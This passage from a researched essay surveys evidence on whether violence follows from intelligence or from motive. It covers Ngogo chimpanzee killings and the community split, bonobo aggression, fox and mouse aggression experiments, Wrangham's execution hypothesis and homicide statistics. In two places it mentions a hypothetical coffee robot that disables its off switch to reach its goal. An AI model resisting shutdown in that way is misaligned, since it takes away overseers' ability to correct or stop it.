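The Ngogo chimpanzees provide the best evidence that killing neighbours benefits the killers. Between 1998 and 2008 they killed 21 neighbours, 13 of them in an area northeast of their territory. In 2009 they expanded into that area, enlarging their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after.

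| | Before the expansion | After the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Births in three years | 15 | 37 |
| An infant's chance of dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected offspring surviving to age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

The chance that a given female would give birth in a year also rose, to about 2.3 times its earlier level, so having more females of breeding age can't fully explain the increase in births. Fewer infants died, so the increase also wasn't due to more females losing infants and becoming fertile again sooner. The researchers also found that the forest had not produced more fruit. They suggest that mothers ate better because they had more land and less competition, and that the weakened neighbours killed fewer Ngogo infants.

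This evidence still comes from one community before and after one event, with no second community for comparison. The estimates are also imprecise. The risk of infant death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 21.5.

Kevin Langergraber, one of the researchers, said in Arizona State University's *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* that the benefits suggest "an evolved, adaptive behavior". The males who did nearly all the killing shared in those benefits, because males of the community had fathered all its infants. The benefits are a plausible ultimate cause of the killing, but they are almost no evidence of its proximate cause, which is what motivated the males at the time. The first killings came more than a decade before the extra births, so a male who attacked a neighbour in 1998 can't have been planning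 for infant survival in 2010.

### The community that split

Ngogo later became the site of a natural experiment in which the chimpanzees' intelligence stayed constant. Its community of about 200 was the largest known, and for two decades its members moved freely between two loose clusters, Western and Central. On 24 June 2015, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*, a Western party approached a Central one, fell silent on hearing it and ran away. The Central chimpanzees chased them. Researchers had never seen anything like this in two decades at the site.

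By 2018 the two clusters were separate communities with separate territories. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the following years, Western chimpanzees attacked the Central group 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The true toll may be much higher, because another 14 adolescent and adult Central males disappeared without having shown signs of illness. The researchers have documented at least two more attacks since their analysis ended in 2024.

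Some of the victims had been the killers' companions for years. *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn, 2026) describes a 2013 photograph of two friends, Garrison and Morton, sitting side by side. Garrison ended up in the Western group and Morton in the Central one, and in 2024 members of the Western group killed Morton.

Between 2014 and 2018, the chimpanzees at Ngogo came to treat some members of their own community as outsiders. Several adult males who may have linked the two clusters died in 2014, and the male hierarchy changed the following year. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, also suspects that the community's size and competition over food and mates strained its relationships. These changes came close together, so the researchers can't say which mattered most. But the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that destructiveness simply follows from intelligence,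 since the same animals, with the same abilities, lived together peacefully and then killed one another.

The split also complicates the imbalance-of-power hypothesis. The Western group began with 83 members and the Central group with 107, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*. Larger groups normally push out smaller ones, but here the smaller group did most of the attacking, reversed its disadvantage in numbers and drove the Central group out of much of the land they had shared. Kevin Lee, another of the researchers, described the Western group as more cohesive (Arizona State University, *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'*, 2026). This is probably compatible with the hypothesis, because the numbers present at each encounter are what matter, and a group that stays together can outnumber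 scattered members of a larger one. Still, it means that total group size is a poor predictor of which side will attack.

Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee communities divide permanently only about once every 500 years. The one earlier report of such a split came from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, where researchers had been feeding the chimpanzees bananas, so critics could attribute the split to the feeding. No one had fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo. Sandel used the label "civil war" with Scientific American but cautioned against it in the university's announcement.

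### How often they fight and how badly

Although chimpanzees kill more often than bonobos, there is little evidence that they are more aggressive in daily life. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,243 aggressive acts in nine groups of chimpanzees and 13 groups of bonobos in zoos. There was no overall difference between the species, either in all aggression or in aggression that involved physical contact. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Bonobo females also attacked males more than chimpanzee females did.

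Zoo groups are fed regularly and have no neighbouring groups, so studying them can't show how either ape treats outsiders. Majolo and colleagues left captive animals out of their survey of primates because captivity can change behaviour. In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (2024), Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues compared 12 wild male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with 14 wild male chimpanzees at Gombe. They used records from observers who had followed one male at a time, for more than 9,000 hours in all. The bonobos took part in aggressive acts 2.8 times as often as the chimpanzees, and in aggression with physical contact three times as often.

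That result may not hold for the species as a whole. Bryon and colleagues cite another comparison, between different sites, in which male chimpanzees had the higher rate of contact aggression. But even one population of bonobos that fight often shows that frequent fighting need not lead to killing.

Male bonobos at Kokolopori formed coalitions in only 1% of their aggressive acts, compared with 13% among the chimpanzees. Mouginot and colleagues think coalitions may be why male chimpanzees fight each other less often. A male chimpanzee who starts a fight may have to face his opponent's allies as well, and he risks losing a partner he needs to defend the territory.

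They support this with the Hawk-Dove game, a standard model of animal contests. Two animals compete for a prize worth *V*. A "hawk" fights until one side suffers an injury with harm *C*, while a "dove" retreats from hawks and shares with other doves. If *C* is greater than *V*, the proportion of hawks settles at *V*/*C*. With a prize of 2 and a harm of 4, half the animals are hawks, and a quarter of contests become real fights because both sides are hawks. If the harm rises to 10, a fifth are hawks and 4% of contests become real fights. So animals that can hurt each other badly may fight less often, and a low rate of aggression may even be a sign that the animals are dangerous.

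This agrees with the weak link that Majolo and colleagues found between mild and lethal aggression across primates. It also weakens any argument that an agent is safe because it rarely behaves aggressively, at least if it rarely has a low-risk opportunity to do so.

### An infant's death at Kokolopori

In August 2024, observers saw the closest thing yet to a lethal attack by bonobos. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting of two communities around a fruiting vine. Four females and a male from one community chased Rose, a female from the other, down to the ground and attacked her. Rose reappeared a few hours later without her 52-day-old daughter.

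No observer saw how the mother and infant became separated. Fifteen minutes after the trouble began, a six-year-old female from the attackers' community was carrying the infant gently. Her adolescent brother then took it, swung it by the arm and dropped it from about three metres. Later their mother, who had been one of the attackers, carried the infant for a day and moved its head towards her nipples, although she probably had little or no milk. The infant died the next afternoon, and she carried the body for two more days. It had a small wound on one hand and no visible injury that would explain the death.

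Gareta García and colleagues call the infant's death a by-product of the attack. That seems right, since nobody saw the attackers target the infant, and one of them then cared for it. The case resembles a failed adoption more than the infanticides at Ngogo. But if a database records only whether a species has ever killed an infant, this case could easily change the entry for bonobos from "no" to "yes".

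Rose's escape is at least as informative. Five attackers had her on the ground but let her get away, and observers noticed her wounds only days later. Other members of her community were nearby, which may have made a more severe attack riskier. Even so, this looks like an opportunity to kill that many chimpanzee patrols would have taken.

### Why bonobos kill less

One explanation for why bonobos kill less is their environment. They live south of the Congo River, where food is more plentiful and more evenly spread, there are no gorillas to compete with, and there are fewer predators. Wilson and colleagues suggest that these conditions let bonobos travel in larger parties, so a hostile patrol seldom finds anyone alone. They say the same of western chimpanzees, which would help explain why western chimpanzees kill so much less than eastern ones. If this is right, bonobos could be just as hostile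 as chimpanzees but have fewer chances to kill at low risk.

Ngogo's forest is highly productive and its chimpanzees are well fed, yet they have the highest killing rate of all, so the food explanation can't simply be that hunger causes killing and plenty prevents it. Abundant food can support a dense population with many males, and killings rise with density and the number of males. But in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, the killing rate stayed low even in the years when the population was denser, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a 2022 review. Two of the four bonobo communities in the 2014 comparison also lived at high density, and neither had a confirmed killing.

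Bonobos also have plenty of contact with their neighbours. Members of different communities can stay together for days, groom each other and share food. James Brooks points out in Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* that bonobos do form stable, distinct groups and can be aggressive, so neither group identity nor aggression is enough to produce lethal conflict. Bonobos may kill less partly because they have fewer opportunities, but they also seem to respond differently than chimpanzees do to the outsiders they meet.

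Female coalitions are another possible explanation. Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, examined 1,786 conflicts between males and females in six wild communities. Males gave way in 61% of them, although males are larger. When females formed coalitions, they targeted a male 85% of the time, and females held higher ranks where such coalitions were more common. The data did not support two other explanations for female power. One was that females gain power when a community has more males, because the males' constant fights produce many losers. The other was that females gain power when several of them appear fertile at once, because no male can guard them all.

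This is good evidence about how females gain power, but the study did not test whether that power prevents killing. Its figures give some reason to doubt that it does. In the Ekalakala community, males gave way in only 18% of conflicts in 2016, while in neighbouring Kokoalongo they gave way in 98% in 2020. If female power were all that stopped male bonobos from killing, we would expect killings in communities like Ekalakala in 2016, but nobody has reported a killing by males there. The observation periods are short, though, and killings are rare even in most chimpanzee communities. The attack on Rose is a further complication because powerful females led it.

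The third explanation, the self-domestication hypothesis, is that safer food supplies allowed female bonobos to band together and to prefer less aggressive males as mates. Over many generations, this would have made males tamer, much as people made dogs tamer than wolves by choosing which animals to breed. If the hypothesis is correct, the two apes differ in an inherited motive, as the motivation explanation requires.

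Mouginot and colleagues found evidence for and against this hypothesis. Male bonobos rarely attacked females, as it predicts. The observed male attacked a female in only 16 of the 521 aggressive acts in the bonobo records, compared with 211 of 654 in the chimpanzee records. But bonobo males who used more physical aggression also mated more often. In the same population, the two males with the highest rates of contact aggression had fathered 80% of the infants sired by the males in the study. Evolution can't be selecting against male aggression in general if the most aggressive males have the most offspring.

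Brian Hare, who helped develop the hypothesis, told The New York Times (2024) that parts of it "clearly need refinement" but that the main contrast remained: "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." The obvious refinement is to separate reactive aggression, an angry response to a threat or frustration, from proactive aggression, a planned attack for a purpose. Chimpanzees' killing raids may be proactive. Selection might have removed the motivation for joint attacks on outsiders without affecting quarrels over mates. Dogs offer a partial parallel, since they cooperate less than wolves in attacks on other groups but still show some kinds of aggression within their own.

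This narrower version fits the evidence best, but it has become harder to refute. It also assumes that the common ancestor killed like a chimpanzee and that bonobos lost the habit, since only that change would be self-domestication. The ancestor may instead have been tolerant like a bonobo, with chimpanzees acquiring the habit later. Comparing two living species can't settle which happened.

### A drive, a calculation or both

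The Ngogo killings look strategic from the outside, because the chimpanzees weakened a rival group, took its land and prospered. An agent with no hostile feelings could do the same if it wanted land and worked out that its neighbours were in the way, just as the coffee robot disables its off switch. Alternatively, chimpanzees may feel hostile towards outsiders and attack them when it seems safe, gaining land without intending to.

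There is good evidence that feelings are involved. In *Social support reduces stress hormone levels in wild chimpanzees*, a 2016 study, a field assistant imitated a rival's drumming by beating on tree roots near the edge of a community's territory. The chimpanzees' hair stood on end and they reassured one another. They crept silently towards the tree, then broke into aggressive displays. Their stress hormone levels matched those in real encounters. In *Uniting against a common enemy*, a 2021 experiment, chimpanzees heard either outsiders' calls or crows and then received food they could fight over. They fought over it after hearing the crows but hardly at all after hearing the outsiders, when they also played more. The outsiders' calls changed how the chimpanzees treated their companions even though no territory was at stake in the test.

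Most of the evidence that chimpanzees calculate when they attack concerns risk. They approach in silence and mostly kill when they greatly outnumber the victim. Wilson and colleagues also note that attackers sometimes pulled an infant from its mother and left her alive when they seemed able to kill her too, which doesn't look like blind rage. But none of this shows that a chimpanzee foresees gaining territory. Chimpanzees could have evolved hostility to outsiders and a tendency to attack when they greatly outnumber them, and this would gain them territory without their understanding why. Banded mongooses do something similar with much smaller brains.

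Two attacks on gorillas suggest that chimpanzees' hostility may not be directed only at other chimpanzees. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) reports that chimpanzees in Gabon's Loango National Park met gorillas peacefully nine times between 2014 and 2018, and twice fed in the same trees. In 2019 they attacked gorillas twice and killed an infant each time. The first attack came at the end of a long patrol into a neighbouring chimpanzee territory, where they had found no rivals, and the second came as they seemed to be starting a patrol. Patrolling may have aroused aggression that they then directed at the gorillas they happened to meet. They may also have been hunting, since they ate the second infant, or removing competitors for food.

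The killings are therefore most likely motivated by hostility, with a fairly simple assessment of risk determining when they happen. Better evidence would come from cases where hostility and territorial gain would lead to different behavior.

| Situation | If hostility drives the attacks | If the attackers calculate territorial gain |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours' land loses its fruit | Attacks continue whenever they are cheap | Attacks become rarer |
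| Disease kills most of the neighbours and leaves land free | Attacks on survivors continue | The group moves in and attacks only those who resist |
| A lone stranger arrives from a distant community | Attack | Little reason to attack |

Field researchers could look for such cases in existing records. They could start with Ngogo, by checking whether its males kept killing their northeastern neighbours after 2009, when they already had the land. Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because selection could have made hostility itself rise and fall with the fruit supply.

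A stricter test would reward the apes in a way their ancestors never encountered. Researchers could play outsiders' calls to captive chimpanzees and deliver food only when the group stayed quiet. Chimpanzees that were calculating their advantage should learn to ignore the calls. If the group instead kept displaying at the loudspeaker and losing food, they would be acting on a drive they couldn't suppress. Running the same test on bonobos would show whether they lack this hostility or are only better at holding it back.

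## Changing aggression by breeding and by brain stimulation

Chimpanzees and bonobos differ in many ways, from diet to female alliances, so comparing them can't isolate what makes chimpanzees kill. Experiments come closer because researchers can change how aggressive an animal is while leaving most of its other traits unchanged. Russian geneticists have done this in foxes by selective breeding, and neuroscientists have done it in mice by switching a small group of brain cells on and off.

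### The farm foxes

In 1959, researchers in Novosibirsk led by the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, for tameness. They started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019, *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*). To test a fox, someone put a gloved hand into its cage. Most foxes reacted with fear, aggression or both, but a few were calmer and came to explore the glove. *Human Social Evolution* reports that the researchers bred from roughly the tamest 10% of each generation.

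The foxes' behaviour changed a great deal within ten generations. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study, describes the tame ones as playful, eager for human contact and about as sociable as dog puppies. The institute also bred a second line for aggression towards people, a trait that fur farms usually try to weed out. Researchers can therefore compare two lines of one species bred for opposite behaviour.

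After the foxes, the institute got a similar result with grey rats, which it bred into tame and aggressive lines. *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes* compares these lines. Lord and colleagues report that the rats' behaviour had changed significantly within 13 generations.

Brian Hare and colleagues tested whether breeding for tameness had also affected the foxes' intelligence. They measured how well kits used human gestures, such as pointing, to find food. After 45 years of breeding, kits from the tame line did as well as dog puppies and better than kits from a line not bred for tameness, although neither line had been selected for this skill. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* offers one explanation, that the tame foxes had lost the fear that kept other foxes from using their existing social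 skills on people, rather than gained a new ability.

Other evidence supports that reading. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* cites findings that fox cubs socialized by people can follow similar gestures, whether or not they come from a tame line. According to *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution*, domesticated animals, including foxes, outperform their wild relatives on problems that involve social cues but not in general cognition. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review, concludes that domestication has changed animals' cognitive capacities only marginally. It adds that domesticated animals keep their ancestors' behaviour, but that this behaviour has become easier or harder to trigger.

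So a large change in aggression came with little or no change in general intelligence, which is good evidence that the two can vary separately, as the motivation explanation requires. However, Belyaev's test measured how a fox responds to a human hand, which is very different from killing another fox. And since nobody bred these foxes for intelligence, the experiment can't show how a more intelligent line would have behaved.

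### Were the founders already tame?

Lord and colleagues show that Belyaev's founding foxes descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had been breeding since the late 1800s. Popular accounts often say instead that he turned wild foxes into something like dogs in ten generations. Quinn reports in *Genetic patterns of world's farmed, domesticated foxes revealed via historical deep-dive* that the first captive foxes on the island often died of stress or killed their young, and that the farmers gradually selected animals that coped better. In 1928 a fur promoter named Leo Frank supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. A photograph from 1922 shows Frank holding a farmed fox in his arms.

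DNA tests are consistent with the documents, since all 24 foxes from the experiment that were tested for maternal ancestry traced back to Canada. Quinn also reports a later study, led by Halie Rando, which found that the Novosibirsk foxes had much the same origins as farm foxes elsewhere.

This makes the ten-generation figure a poor guide to how quickly a wild animal could become tame. The breeders were selecting among temperaments that already existed in a fairly friendly population. When Belyaev tried to start from wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and the experiment ended.

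But the criticism barely weakens the inference about aggression and intelligence. That inference requires only inherited differences in temperament that people can select for without changing general ability much, so it holds even if selection for tameness began earlier, in Canada. Lord and colleagues point out that chance can cause large genetic differences between small populations, but chance is unlikely to explain why the foxes' behaviour changed in the direction the breeders chose.

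### Switching attack on and off in mice

Breeding takes years and alters many genes at once, whereas stimulating the brain can change one animal's behaviour within seconds. Researchers have long known that an electric current in the medial hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, can make an animal attack. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, a 2017 review, lists cats, rats, chickens and monkeys among the species that respond this way. But a current also excites nerve fibres passing through the region, so these experiments couldn't identify which cells caused the attacks.

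Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011) solved this problem in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus* by using optogenetics, a method that makes chosen cells respond to light. They injected a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein into a small area called the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl). Blue light from an implanted fibre then made the infected cells fire.

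A male alone in his cage did little when the light came on, except occasionally explore more. If another mouse was present, he attacked it within four or five seconds. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, but most did when the light was on, and some attacked a rubber glove.

| Target | Males that attacked it when the light was on |
|---|---|
| Female or castrated male | 11 of 16 |
| Anaesthetized mouse, lying still | 6 of 10 |
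| Anaesthetized mouse, moved by the experimenters | All |
| Inflated glove, lying still | 2 of 8 |
| Inflated glove, moved by the experimenters | 6 of 8 |

The effect depended heavily on location. When the virus had infected neighbouring parts of the ventromedial hypothalamus as heavily as the target area, the light made mice freeze or flee instead of attacking. Stimulating areas around the ventromedial hypothalamus produced no attacks.

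The researchers also tested whether silencing the VMHvl cells would reduce aggression. In 33 males, they gave these cells a protein that stops a cell from firing when the drug ivermectin is present. After a dose, the males took longer to attack an intruder and spent less time attacking, and a quarter never attacked. Eight days later their aggression was back to normal, and a second dose reduced it again. The drug did not impair their balance on a rotating rod or their interest in mounting females, so it hadn't simply made them weak or ill.

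Three-quarters of the mice still attacked after this area was silenced, so the 2017 review's claim that silencing it "abolishes" natural attacks between males is an overstatement. Some of the relevant cells were probably still working, because in the four mice that Lin and colleagues checked, the virus had reached more than half, but not all, of the cells active during a fight.

### A motive or a command to bite?

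Several findings suggest that these cells influence the motive to attack and don't just trigger the movements. Mice didn't bite the air when the light came on, so they needed a target. The light's effect also depended on what else the mouse was doing. Before mating began, the light made males attack a female in more than 80% of trials, but once they were mating, the same light often didn't make them attack. Light four times as bright still did so in five of seven males. That looks like competition between two motives, which a simple reflex would not show.

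The state can also outlast its trigger. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) held each mouse still while it watched other mice fight, which activates many of the same cells as fighting does. They then took the fighters away and used light to stimulate five of the observer's cells for two seconds at a time, every 20 seconds. Activity in the wider group of connected cells rose with each of the first three pulses and faded only slowly between them. When the researchers stimulated five cells of a different type in the same area, activity fell back to its starting level after each pulse. The first group seems to hold a level of aggressive arousal, much as a person can stay irritable after a quarrel. The mice couldn't fight during the experiment, so it doesn't show that an urge to attack also lasts.

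The best evidence for a motive comes from mice that work for the chance to fight. In one experiment, 76 males could poke their noses into either of two ports. One did nothing, and the other brought in a weaker male for a few seconds. Forty-three learned to use the second port, and by the end of training they attacked about 97% of the time. They poked less often if a barrier prevented them from attacking, or if the visitor was not a male that had lost many fights. They apparently wanted to attack and win, rather than just have company.

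Silencing the VMHvl made these males seek fewer fights, but it made no difference when the same mice had learned to poke for water. The movement was the same in both tasks, so the desire for a fight depended on these cells. Stimulating the area made the males seek the next fight sooner.

In *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*, Goodwin, Anumolu and colleagues (2026) compared 35 male mice that pressed a lever to get an intruder with 31 that received intruders about as often without having to press for them. Both groups attacked on a similar share of trials, for about as long, and aimed at the same parts of the body, but their patterns of brain activity differed. Two attacks can look almost identical and still come from different motives, which makes it hard to infer a motive from behaviour alone.

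Together, the mouse experiments are strong evidence that a dedicated motive to attack exists. Stimulating a mouse's brain with light doesn't make it more intelligent, and the mouse gains no food, mate or territory by biting a glove. The experiments also avoid the circularity that weakens the motivation explanation elsewhere, because researchers can increase or decrease the motive and observe the effect.

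These experiments show that a drive can produce violence, but they don't show that all violence needs one. Someone who poisons a relative for an inheritance may feel calm, and the coffee robot that disables its off switch feels nothing. The mice that sought out fights were working for a reward that came within seconds. They did not choose a victim days ahead, recruit allies or hide their intentions, as people who plan a killing often do. Nearly all this work used males, because female mice seldom attack in these tests.

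### Wrangham's account of human violence

Planned killing is central to Richard Wrangham's account of human evolution. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), he notes that reactive (hot-tempered) and proactive (planned) aggression differ in their biology. He thinks humans are unusual in combining very little reactive aggression with a great capacity for proactive aggression. Fights within a group are, by his estimate, 100 to 1,000 times rarer among humans than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos, yet people everywhere have carried out planned killings.

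To explain this combination, Wrangham builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's execution hypothesis. Boehm argued that our ancestors lived under alpha males, who dominated a group by winning fights, until the males they bullied began to band together and kill them. Men with violent tempers then left fewer descendants. An alliance that could kill the strongest man in the group could kill anyone, so selfish people and troublemakers were also at risk. Over many generations this favoured people who kept their tempers and followed the rules. Wrangham calls this decline in reactive aggression self-domestication, as in the hypothesis about bonobos.

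Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, argues that language let men kill a stronger rival with little risk to themselves. A man who attacks such a rival alone is likely to get hurt. If he can talk to others first, they can find out who agrees, choose a moment and strike when the victim can't fight back. In the earlier example of chimpanzee raids, killing a rival was worthwhile only if the risk of serious injury was below 2%. If the same limit applies here, attacking alone would not be worthwhile, since the risk might be 50%, but ambushing a sleeping bully as a group would be, since the risk might be less than 1%.

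Executions among recent hunter-gatherers fit this description. Most often the community delegates one man, typically a relative of the victim, to kill by ambush. Choosing a relative presumably makes revenge less likely. Sometimes a group attacks together, or one man kills on his own and the others approve afterwards. A man who kills without approval may look like a danger to everyone and become the next victim.

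### Why chimpanzees did not domesticate themselves

Chimpanzees sometimes kill adults of their own community too, so Wrangham has to explain why these killings haven't made them gentler. Boehm thought the chimpanzees singled out bullies much as humans do. Wrangham reexamined the 13 severe gang attacks on males that Boehm had collected and found little sign of planning. In four of the five attacks that observers saw from the start, the victim had walked up to his attackers.

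| | Chimpanzees against neighbours | Chimpanzees against their own community | Human executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attack begins | Attackers search for a victim, stalk him and strike at once | Usually from a quarrel or chance meeting | People agree on the victim in advance |
| Number of attackers | Usually six or more | Often five or fewer | Often one, with the group's approval |
| Danger to the attackers | Very low | Some suffer wounds | Low |
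| Effect on bullying | None reported | The leader of the attack keeps or gains the top rank | Removes the bully |

The death of Pimu, an alpha male in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains, shows how opportunistic these attacks can be. Pimu was grooming a rival when, for no obvious reason, he bit the rival's hand. Pimu was wounded in the fight that followed. Nine minutes after the fight began, four other males arrived and attacked him on and off for more than two hours, killing him. Their leader, Alofu, became the new alpha male.

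Wrangham suggests that chimpanzees can attack neighbours proactively because any outsider will do as a victim, whereas inside a community they would first need to agree on a target. This fits events at Ngogo, where males killed former companions after the community split and everyone on the other side became an outsider. But 13 cases is a small sample, and observers saw only the aftermath of three.

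### What the fossils show

Domesticated animals tend to have lighter bodies, shorter faces with smaller teeth, smaller differences between the sexes and smaller brains than their wild relatives. If executions made humans tamer, our skeletons may show similar changes. The earliest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old. They have shorter faces, smaller teeth and less prominent brow ridges than earlier humans, and these trends continued. Brains began to shrink only in the last 30,000 years or so. Neanderthals, our close relatives, show no such signs.

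Wrangham dates the start of self-domestication to about 300,000 years ago, which leaves at least 12,000 generations, plenty for even weak selection to work. Suppose 90% of people had a tendency to violent temper that always passed from parent to child, and executions left them with 1% fewer surviving children than everyone else. After about 460 generations, or 11,500 years, only 8% of people would have it. The same calculation applies to any steady disadvantage, so we can't tell from the time available whether execution or something milder was responsible.

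The fossil argument depends on a link between tameness and bones, and the criticism of the fox experiment seriously weakens the evidence for that link. Lord and colleagues set three tests for any trait said to come with tameness. It should appear or spread when selection for tameness begins, be more common in the selected animals, and be more common in the tamer individuals among them. They examined foxes and seven other species and found none in which the evidence met all three tests. White patches were more common in the tame foxes (12% against 1%), but they had already appeared in foxes on Prince Edward Island before the experiment. Skull shape, which matters most for the human fossils, did not distinguish the tame foxes from the others.

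*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* argues that changes in how domesticated animals reproduce explain their shared traits better than tameness does. Wrangham replies to doubts of this kind that the syndrome only requires the traits to occur together more often than by chance. This definition is reasonable, but it makes a short face weak evidence of a mild temper in any one species, including ours.

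Genetic evidence gives the account some independent support. The gene BAZ1B affects neural crest cells, which help form the face and many other tissues in an embryo. These cells appear to develop and spread more slowly in modern humans than they did in Neanderthals. But Wrangham accepts that the link between these cells and tameness is plausible but unproven. Skull injuries, the most direct evidence, don't favour either side. In one comparison, about 5% of both Neanderthal and early modern human skulls had injuries, and it is hard to tell a fighting injury from a hunting accident.

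### Other explanations for human docility

Wrangham compares nine explanations for human docility and rejects most of them because they don't explain what stopped the strongest bully from taking whatever he wanted. Women may have preferred gentler men, for example, but among chimpanzees and baboons, aggressive males often force females to mate anyway. Hare proposes that bigger brains brought more self-control. That might explain why most men held back, but not why men who didn't would have fewer children.

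The strongest rival explanation is ostracism, since a group that can talk could refuse to share food with a bully without killing him. Wrangham answers that nobody has shown that ostracism works without the threat of death, and that a living outcast can come back for revenge. But nobody knows how common executions were in the distant past either, and no formal model yet shows when killing a selfish alpha male would benefit the killers.

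Wrangham also rejects weapons as the main cause because no new weapon appeared at the right time. People had good spears 400,000 years ago, and the first known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old. Language can't be ruled out in the same way, because nobody knows when it developed. Wrangham concedes that it is harder to explain why our ancestors had better language than Neanderthals before self-domestication began. Some researchers think that tameness came first and made complex language possible. If so, planned executions can't have started self-domestication, although they could have sped it up later.

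The account is therefore a plausible hypothesis, but the evidence for its claims about origins is weak. Its description of people today is better supported. Humans fight within their groups far less often than chimpanzees do, and they plan killings that chimpanzees apparently can't.

### Fewer fights and better-planned killings

If Wrangham is right, intelligence affected the two kinds of aggression in opposite ways. Language and planning made deliberate killing easier and more reliable, and the threat of being killed this way gradually made people less quick to fight. Intelligence would therefore have reduced everyday fights while increasing a group's ability to kill a victim its members had agreed on.

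Much of this fits the joint explanation. Low-ranking male chimpanzees would presumably also benefit from getting rid of a bully, but they can't organize it. Humans had the same interest and became able to act on it. The account goes beyond the joint explanation by making motives partly a product of intelligence. The ability to plan killings helped determine which temperaments survived, so over thousands of generations it changed what people were inclined to do. Someone who looked only at today's clever, mild-tempered humans might miss this selection and conclude that intelligence simply calms people down.

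The executioners' motives remain unclear. No experiment has shown whether a man who ambushes a relative on his group's behalf needs anything like the arousal that makes a mouse attack a glove. He may be afraid of the victim, loyal to the people who chose him or worried about what they will do if he refuses. Boehm thought moral outrage could make a human group "a still more efficient killing machine". If planned killing can arise from all these motives, a decline in hot temper would do little to prevent it.

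## Which people are violent: sex, age and cognitive ability

Species are hard to compare because no intelligence test suits meerkats, chimpanzees and people equally well. This is much less of a problem when comparing people with each other. Some armies have given the same intelligence test to almost every young man in their country, and courts record who commits violent crimes. The simple intelligence explanation predicts that people with higher scores will be more violent, and the motivation explanation does not.

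### Young men

In 2024 the world's homicide rate was 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, down from 5.9 in 2015, and 80% of the victims were men, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. Men made up an even larger share of homicide suspects, at 90% of those known to police in 2021, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) report *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021* (2023).

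Killers also tend to be young. UNODC's *Homicide and Youth* reports that about 44% of homicide suspects in 68 countries were aged 15 to 29. Most of those countries are in the Americas, where this age group is 23% of the population, or in Europe, where it is 16%. Young men are also the most likely victims. In the Americas in 2021, homicide killed 53.6 of every 100,000 men aged 15 to 29, about nine times the world rate for people of all ages.

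Differences in intelligence can't explain this pattern. Men and women have about the same average scores on general intelligence tests, yet there are nine male suspects for every female one. Mental speed peaks in early adulthood, but knowledge keeps growing, so a 45-year-old is probably better at planning a murder than a 20-year-old.

In *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence* (1985), the psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly offered an evolutionary explanation based on how unequally men reproduce. Suppose there are ten men and ten women, and each woman has four children. If each man also fathers four, he has little to gain by fighting the others. If two men father 16 each and the other eight father one each, a man gains a great deal by becoming one of the two, and a man who expects to have no children has little to lose by trying. Wilson and Daly argued that selection made people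 most willing to take dangerous risks at the age and in the sex where this competition was fiercest, especially if their own prospects were poor. They called the result the "young male syndrome".

In a review of the homicides in Detroit in 1972, killers and victims were often both young, single, unemployed men. Farsang and Kocsor (2016) describe how this similarity led to the idea that many homicides, perhaps most, are contests over status that begin with something trivial.

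*Killing the competition* (Daly and Wilson, 1990) compared rates of killing between unrelated people of the same sex in Canada, England and Wales, Chicago, and Detroit. The yearly rate ranged from 3.7 per million people in England and Wales to 216.3 in the most violent of the four places, a 58-fold difference. Yet the pattern by sex and age was virtually identical in all four.

The identical pattern is good evidence for a shared motive, but that motive explains little by itself, because young men in Detroit and England can't differ 58-fold in inborn competitiveness. Guns, policing, poverty and gangs presumably determine how often a quarrel over respect ends in a death. The pattern could also arise because all four places share much of their culture and taught boys similar ideas about manhood. UNODC's suspect figures come from a far wider range of countries, which makes an explanation specific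 to these four places less likely, although gangs recruit young men in many of those countries too.

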